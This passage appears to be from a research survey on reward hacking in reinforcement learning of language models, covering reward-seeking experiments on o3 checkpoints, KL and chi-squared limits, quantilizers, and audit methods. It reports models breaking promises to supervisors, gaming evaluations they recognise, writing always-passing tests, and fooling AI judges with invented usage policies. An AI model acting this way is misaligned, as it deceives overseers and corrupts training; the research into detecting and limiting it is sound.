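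The experiment was designed to make hacking likely, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often ordinary production models attempt sabotage. Khalifa and colleagues' models also went from cheating on puzzles to cheating on programming problems, but that is a much smaller step than going from cheating to sabotage. After standard safety training on chat conversations, Anthropic's model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. More varied safety training helped to correct this.

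### Does the policy learn to follow the grader?

A model that tries to do what users want and one that tries to please its grader behave identically when users and the grader want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies the same tasks.

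The team used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
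| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents that favoured completion hardly changed its behaviour. Those that favoured honesty almost stopped it from breaking the promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets reduced the rate well below its original level, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

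Tests of coding style showed a similar but less uniform trend. These tests used choices in which neither option was more honest or more useful. For example, the documents said that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often on average. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend is therefore unlikely to be due to a general increase in sensitivity to the documents.

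Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Contrasting documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the hacking version's by 86. Reward hacking and reward-seeking therefore appear linked, at least in models trained specifically to cheat.

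The checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The test could also miss some of the reward-seeking it is meant to detect. In several examples, a model recognised the conflict as an evaluation and chose the users' preference because it expected a grader to reward that choice. Such a model would look well behaved on this test even though it was seeking reward.

An attempt to reproduce the result on a different model found no such effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo may have had too little training, or too few kinds of task, for reward-seeking to develop. Still, it shows that rewarding correct answers does not always produce the trend seen in o3.

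### Why varied training might favour general strategies

A model can practise a general habit, such as working out what the grader rewards, in every environment, but it can practise a trick that works in one environment only there. Suppose there are 100 environments and practice in one is worth a tenth as much in each of the others. One unit of direct practice in every environment then gives the general habit $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ units of useful practice in each, compared with one unit for a trick that doesn't transfer.

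The essay *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of this idea. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate local skills because it starts out more effective or because it improves faster with practice. If it starts out more effective and transfers at least as well as those skills, adding more kinds of environment makes it more likely to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must then be for it to dominate, and this relationship is roughly linear when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

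Commenters on the essay objected that reward-seeking may need local skill in each task and offer little beyond it, in which case the policy would do better to improve that skill directly. They also objected that the essay's model ignores how hard each approach is to learn, and that useful abilities such as arithmetic transfer across environments too, so varied training should also favour them. The essay presents the idea that more varied training leads to more reward-seeking as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

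Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account of why some traits spread during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address them. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help explain why o3 and Olmo gave different results, since the two runs may have put different pressures on the same trait.

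Even if a general tendency develops, it needn't be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise. A model might instead pursue whatever makes its current behaviour likely to survive training. Techniques such as inoculation prompting could also help a well-behaved model earn nearly as much reward as one that pursues reward.

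In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how training can select one hidden tendency over another. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to multiple-choice questions in two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. At first, the model chose each role about half the time.

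The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions when they were labelled B. This failure occurred without any grading errors.

In another experiment, each question included a year. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. Developers who kept correcting the model on the newest tasks would see progress each time, while the next year's failures remained. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these roles deliberately and do not expect natural failures to be so neat. The experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often ordinary training creates them.

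## What limits on distance from the starting model guarantee

Developers can check only a few outputs, but they can limit how far training moves the policy from its starting point. If the starting policy rarely misbehaves, a policy close to it should rarely misbehave too, but this depends on how the developer measures closeness. A limit on KL divergence, the usual measure, can let a very rare behaviour become common.

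### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average score minus a cost for distance, where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the cost:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The policy with the highest possible $J$ is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1:

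$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a belief update in which the starting policy is the prior, the scores are the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

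Two outputs with the same score have the same probability ratio under $\pi^*$ as under the starting policy. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of the starting policy's outputs, including a harmful type that makes up one in a million of all outputs. Even if $\beta$ is tiny, $\pi^*$ raises the probability of each accepted output only about tenfold, so the harmful type rises to about ten in a million.

The danger comes when the harmful type scores higher than everything else. A score advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With scores of 0 or 1 and *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, that factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. On a prompt where the grader accepts only the harmful type, the best policy would then produce it almost every time. With a coefficient of 0.36, the factor would be about 16. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its exact optimum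 is somewhat different.

### How far each limit lets a rare behaviour grow

Suppose again that one in a million of the starting policy's outputs is of a harmful type, and that the grader gives this type the highest scores.

Best-of-16 sampling keeps the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, so it can return a harmful output only if at least one of the 16 is harmful. If each output has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{16}$, or about 16 in a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) applies the same reasoning to single outputs. If the starting model produces an output with probability $p$, best-of-$n$ multiplies that probability by at most $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, which is never more than $n$.

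A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For example, it might draw 1,600 outputs and choose one of the best 100. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed quantilizers as an alternative to maximising a flawed objective. Each output in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and all others drop to zero. With $q = 1/16$, the harmful type can therefore reach at most 16 in a million. The same holds for any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative:

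$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[c]$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, quantilizers are optimal among methods with this guarantee. Best-of-16 has the same 16-fold limit, but its outputs average about the 94th percentile of the starting policy's scores, while the quantilizer's average about the 97th.

To find what a KL limit allows, divide all outputs into the harmful type and the rest. Merging outputs into groups can't increase KL divergence, so if the harmful type has probability $p$ at the start and $a$ after training,

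$$D_{\text{KL}} \ge a \ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

The two sides are equal if training scales all harmful outputs by one factor and all other outputs by another. Setting the right-hand side equal to the limit and solving for $a$ therefore gives the highest probability that the limit permits:

| Limit | Highest probability of the harmful type |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.0016% |
| Quantilizer, top sixteenth | 0.0016% |
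| Quantilizer, top 1% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% |

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Another policy at the same distance could produce the harmful type 10,000 times as often as best-of-16, because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the density ratio. To guarantee the same 16 in a million, a KL limit would have to be about 0.00003 nats, which would leave almost no room to learn.

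A fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ can give a better guarantee than a fixed distance. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio under $\pi^*$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so a coefficient of 0.36 has roughly the same effect as a 16-fold cap. But developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. With a target of 1 nat and a grader that accepts only the harmful type, the coefficient would fall to about 0.09 and the harmful type would reach the 9.5% in the table. The fixed-coefficient guarantee also applies only to the optimum, which training may not reach.

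Averaging over prompts weakens a KL limit further. A policy with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could be 10 nats from the starting policy on one prompt in a hundred and unchanged on the others.

A developer can also cap the density ratio directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes a trained policy, lowers any probability above a chosen multiple of its starting value to that multiple, and rescales the result to sum to 1. It uses calibration data to choose a multiple that keeps the estimated risk below a target. The rescaling loosens the cap. If training had raised the harmful type to 76% and no other ratio exceeded 16, a cap of 16 would first cut it to 16 in a million, and rescaling the remaining 24% would then raise it to about 68 in a million.

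### The starting policy has to be acceptable

All these limits multiply the starting probability, so they offer little protection if that probability is already high. The lone opening brace that Lyu and colleagues planted made up 2.46% of one starting policy's outputs. A quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ could raise that to 39%, and best-of-16 could raise it to 33%. *Conformal Policy Control* requires, as its first assumption, that the initial policy's risk already be within the target.

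*When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for policies that imitate a human teacher. A teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should at least remember to penalise their own common mistakes. This argument is less convincing for a language model trained on text from many sources, or on worked examples that include some cheating, as in Countdown-Code.

The bounds also apply to only one choice at a time. A quantilizer that picked from the top half of the options at each of 20 steps could make a particular sequence $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. The bound would then give no protection against a sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

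### When a few scores are enormous

In the table, the harmful type only has to outscore the alternatives. KL limits have another weakness if mistaken scores can be extremely large. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that score within that limit.

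The proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose the chance that an output from the starting model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for every $t \ge 1$, which gives an average score of 1.5. A policy that produces outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases also raises the average by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

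If those enormous scores are mistakes, the grader reports a large improvement while nearly every output is as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. But they also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

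To see which case is more realistic, the researchers examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could use to raise its average score much while staying close to the starting model. Producing the best string 1% of the time would move the policy about 13 nats from the starting model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the researchers warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

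These results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, since reward models like theirs appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They describe a grader that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, so selecting for ever higher scores can't keep improving quality, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

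A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, and a developer can clip other scores to a fixed range. But clipping can hide differences that matter, and a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist within the limit, not that training finds them. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized learning with an imperfect reward model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

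### Chi-squared divergence penalises large ratios more

The chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio itself, where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that exploits scores above a million has a much smaller KL divergence than the one that exploits scores above 1,000, but a much larger chi-squared divergence (100 million versus 100,000). If the starting policy's scores have standard deviation $s$, a policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average score by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The standard deviation here is about 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 15 would allow a gain of at most 3.4.

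The quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ has a chi-squared divergence of exactly 15 and a KL divergence of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats. A limit at that KL divergence would let the one-in-a-million type reach a probability of 24%. A limit at that chi-squared divergence would hold it to 0.39%, still about 240 times the quantilizer's maximum.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence to learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Its method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). The best policy under a chi-squared penalty weights each output by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and drops outputs below the threshold. If the threshold is 0, an output scoring 10 gets ten times the weight of an output scoring 1. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, it gets about 8,100 times the weight.

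Their guarantee concerns the number of labels. KL-based methods may need labels that cover every policy training could reach, while χPO needs them to cover only the good policy the developer hopes to match. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the labelled outputs come from the starting policy. The researchers also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee without assuming that raters' preferences follow from scores.

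A chi-squared penalty still doesn't correct a wrong score. In the earlier example of the lucky label, the best policy under a KL penalty produced the overrated output 94% of the time. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient lowers that to 72%, so most outputs are still bad.

Training the model to imitate preferred responses is another possible restraint. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) considers three responses with starting probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and a single comparison in which the first beat the second. DPO can fit this comparison perfectly by never producing the second response. Nothing then determines how it divides the probability between the other two, so the third response, which was never compared with anything, could rise to 50%. Adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred response moves all the probability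 to the first.

Liu and colleagues prove that this combination limits overoptimization, but Huang and colleagues dispute that the proof applies to language models. The proof requires the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this property.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later extended the chi-squared idea to reinforcement learning with heavy-tailed scores. They used the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and higher orders penalise large density ratios more. They proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the score gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

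To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, which kept the ranking but stretched the extremes. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model. Higher-order penalties gave steadier results. The researchers had to create the heavy tails artificially because ordinary reward models seemed light-tailed on familiar prompts.

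### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

Even a tight KL limit only keeps the policy close to the model the developer actually has. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a starting policy that learned to predict the actions of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor may give a small probability to an action those people would never take, because the data don't rule it out. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability.

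KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because two policies that are both close to a third can be infinitely far from each other. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the trained policy both take it 1% of the time. The trained policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the trusted people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. But the trained policy's divergence from the trusted people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

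The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then pursue the highest score. If the event has never happened, the data can't count against this explanation. If describing the event and the new behaviour adds 20 bits to an explanation that fits the data, the imitator gives the longer explanation at least $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, of the weight it gives the original. A trained policy can then switch to the new behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues.

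More data helps very little. As the imitator gains experience, the simplest new event still to come becomes more complex, but its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either prevented learning or became negligible once the policy found a high-scoring strategy. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation.

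With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the grader gave each one a neutral 0.5. The policy used much of the limit on the first few empty messages, after which the imitator also gave further empty messages a high probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

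A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if its starting probability is at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations contain a teacher who keeps answering with silence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, the silences became no less frequent, and with 20 nats the silences became more frequent. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an output, not the average per token.

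The idealised imitator is impossible to build, and silence is a mild failure. The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can be enough to redirect a language model into simple behaviour that its training data rarely contains, but it doesn't confirm that the highest-scoring strategies tend to be simple. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves, would be worse than limiting KL. It could let the policy take an action that the starting policy never takes, which a finite KL limit rules out.

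The paper proposes a more cautious imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to those people. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for language models. It would also need people on hand to help, and staying close to human behaviour could prevent the policy from far exceeding human ability.

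### What KL penalties do in practice

Developers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty at all. The teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, as *AgentMath* did, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the options directly. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems, with either a rule-based checker or a small AI judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

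| | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the AI judge, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model's accuracy, which fell to 1.9% without it. Without a penalty, the policies learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

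Gradient regularization penalises the squared size of the gradient instead of limiting distance from the starting policy. The gradient's size measures how quickly the average score changes as training adjusts the weights. The idea is that an exploit often depends on exact details such as formatting, so a small change in the policy would lose its high score, while good answers should keep theirs. The penalty therefore steers training towards policies whose scores are less sensitive to small changes. It increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was a small addition compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the outputs.

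In a separate test with learned reward models and no checker, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of these comparisons after training with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

The researchers also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically make the current policy the new reference. In theory, each completed stage multiplies an output's weight by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so the best policy after $i$ stages is the same as under a single penalty of $\beta/i$. Resets should therefore do no better than a weaker penalty. But when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, resets raised its win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them. Resets helped two of the other three models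 and made almost no difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the long stages between resets, in which the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate.

Neither method provides a guarantee like the ones for quantilizers and best-of-$n$. If each of five stages can raise an output's probability 16-fold, together they can raise it $16^5$-fold, or about a millionfold. Gradient regularization could even favour an exploit that works over a wide range of outputs. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepts any answer containing "python", and it might reward such an exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the general risk but did not see the problem in their experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

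A KL penalty doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against AI judges that gave scores without reasoning first. The policies showed similar reward hacking at KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, so the team trained without a penalty by default. Training against judges that reasoned first produced policies that a stronger judge also rated highly, but some of these policies had learned to fool both judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

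### Limits also hold back useful discoveries

A distance limit restricts a good proof and an exploit equally if both start equally rare and score equally well. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, practice raised the success rate more than 350-fold, to 35%. Capping the increase at 16-fold would have stopped it at 1.6%. The same cap would hardly affect the graph-colouring task, where training raised accuracy only eightfold, from 12% to 96%. Distance limits therefore restrict improvement most on tasks where the starting policy rarely succeeds, which are also the tasks where exploration has the most to discover.

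A KL penalty can also preserve mistakes that training would otherwise remove. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in a setting where rejections on other prompts would have suppressed the hacks.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no regularizer can avoid this trade-off in general if it uses only the policy and the grader's verdicts. When the grader accepts both a correct output and a hack, its verdicts don't distinguish them, so the regularizer makes the same update whichever one is the hack. An update that makes the hack rarer in one case therefore makes the correct output rarer in the other. To guarantee fewer hacks without making correct outputs rarer, a developer needs information about correctness that the grader doesn't provide.

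## How audits with a stronger check limit the risk

An audit can give a developer information about correctness that the grader's rewards lack. The developer picks some of the policy's outputs and checks them with a slower or more expensive evaluator, such as an expert, a full test suite, or a stronger model that can run the code. The budget covers only a fraction of the outputs, so the benefit depends on which ones the developer picks and how training uses the results.

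### What the training record can't reveal

As the limits of regularizers illustrate, when a grader accepts two outputs and one is a hack, the developer can't tell which from the grader's verdicts or from anything else they can log during training. With the same random seed, every sample, probability and gradient would be identical if the other output were the hack.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives limits on monitoring from this. A monitor that uses only the training record raises an alarm equally often whether or not some accepted outputs are hacks, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Even given that hacks exist, the monitor can't reliably identify them, because for any accepted output there is a truth consistent with the record under which the monitor mislabels that output at least half the time. Grading more samples with the same grader doesn't help.

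These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the task requires, but a monitor can still do well if it knows something about the task. A person can see the mistake in a solution that counts 9 as a prime because they know arithmetic that the rewards don't contain.

### Turning audits into a correction

The same paper proposes a way to use this outside knowledge during training. Let $g$ be the direction in which the grader's reward pushes the policy's weights, and let $h$ be the direction that would make the audited hacks more likely. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of $h$ from the update. The paper's version, called projected audit correction, first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

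$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Take a policy with three possible outputs, each with its own adjustable score: a correct one with a probability of 30%, a hack with 30%, and a rejected output with 40%. Subtracting $h$ alone makes the hack less likely, but about 65% of the probability it loses goes to the rejected output. The projected correction raises the correct output's score, lowers the hack's by the same amount, and leaves the rejected output's score alone. For a small step, all the probability the hack loses then goes to the correct output. The grader's reward still pushes the hack up at the same time, so in this example $\lambda$ must exceed 0.96 before the hack becomes less likely overall.

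The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could hack the grader by copying the hint. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

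The method's guarantee applies to the policy at one point in training and assumes that the audits cover the hacks. As training changes the policy, a correction based on old audits can become less effective or even push training in the wrong direction.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share $f$ of the policy's outputs has a certain flaw, and an auditor always recognises it. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs are all clean is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

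$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the flaw were more common than this, $n$ clean audits in a row would be less than 5% likely. After 300 clean audits, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs have the flaw.

A 1% bound may not be enough. With 256 outputs per step, 1% is about 2.6 outputs, and a grader that always accepts the flaw would reward all of them. In one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began at an exposure of 1.92 rewarded outputs per step. Lowering the bound below that level would take more than 400 clean audits.

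A developer can get more from the same number of audits by sampling only outputs that the grader accepted, since a rejected output can't be a rewarded hack. If the grader accepts a fifth of the 256 outputs, 300 clean audits of accepted outputs limit the hacks to about 0.5 per step. But these audits can't find good outputs that the grader rejected.

An auditor who misses half of the flawed outputs needs twice as many audits for the same bound. If the auditor shares the grader's blind spot, the audits provide no bound, and the correlation between judges in Kohli's work suggests that choosing a model from another company wouldn't solve this.

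The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Suppose a flaw starts at 1% of outputs and its odds grow by a fifth at every step, so that it reaches 28% after 20 steps. A developer who runs all 300 audits before training has a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, but no further chance if those audits miss it. A developer who runs 15 audits per step has a 95% chance of finding it within nine steps, after at most 135 audits, when it makes up about 4% of outputs.

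### Which outputs to audit first

Random audits are the right way to measure how common a flaw is, but they may not be the best way to stop training from reinforcing it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a fixed budget of strong checks during GRPO. They choose outputs by how strongly training would reinforce a hack, whereas Asghari and colleagues chose outputs for labelling by how uncertain the reward model was.

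If a group has $K$ outputs and the grader accepts $k$ of them, each accepted output has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

This is the GRPO formula again, in the version that divides by $K-1$ when computing the standard deviation. For groups of 16 it gives:

| Accepted outputs in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

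Twelve audits can cover either one group with 12 accepted outputs, whose advantages add up to 6.7, or 12 groups with one accepted output each, whose advantages add up to 45. If hacks are equally common in both sets of outputs, auditing the 12 groups corrects almost seven times as much undeserved reinforcement.

The method, low-pass budgeted audits, therefore works through each batch as follows:

1. Count the accepted outputs in every group and set aside the groups with none.
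2. Sort the rest from fewest accepted outputs to most, breaking ties at random.
3. Audit every accepted output in each group, in that order, until the next group no longer fits the budget. The budget is a fixed share of all accepted outputs in the batch.
4. Audit that next group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of accepted outputs.
5. Give each caught hack a corrected reward and compute the advantages as usual.

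Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 accepted outputs, 24 in total, and the budget covers audits of eight, a third of the total. Auditing the first three groups uses six audits. The fourth group needs six more but only two remain, so the method audits that group with a probability of one third. As hacks disappear, the grader accepts fewer outputs, so the method usually needs fewer audits.

Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks of any method that audits whole groups, chooses them only by the number of accepted outputs, and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with more accepted outputs than in one with fewer.

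### What reward a caught hack should get

The obvious correction is to give a caught hack the reward of an ordinary failure. In one of the two test environments, an accepted output earns 3.5 and a well-formed failure 0.5. In a group of 16 with four hacks and 12 such failures, this correction gives every output the same reward:

| Treatment of the four hacks | Their reward | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
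|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| Reward removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −1.68 | 0.56 |

With the reward removed, the audited group has no effect on the policy. Unaudited groups still reinforce their hacks, so the total update can still favour hacking. Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty of $2b-a$, where $a$ is the reward for an accepted output and $b$ is the reward for a failure. This penalty is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it, so it exactly reverses the advantages in a group whose accepted outputs are all hacks. Audited groups can then cancel the effect of unaudited ones, though training also mildly reinforces the ordinary failures in the audited groups.

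### Results in two coding environments

The first environment uses programming problems from LeetCode. Its weak grader runs either the real tests or a test function that the output supplies, so the policy can write a test that always passes. The strong check is the real test suite. The second environment is Countdown-Code, where the most common hack replaces the target number. Its strong check evaluates the expression against the original numbers and target. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. Each run lasted 40 steps and began from a checkpoint where about a quarter of outputs were already hacks.

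In the LeetCode environment, the share of hacks in the last ten steps was:

| Audited outputs | Caught hacks get | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
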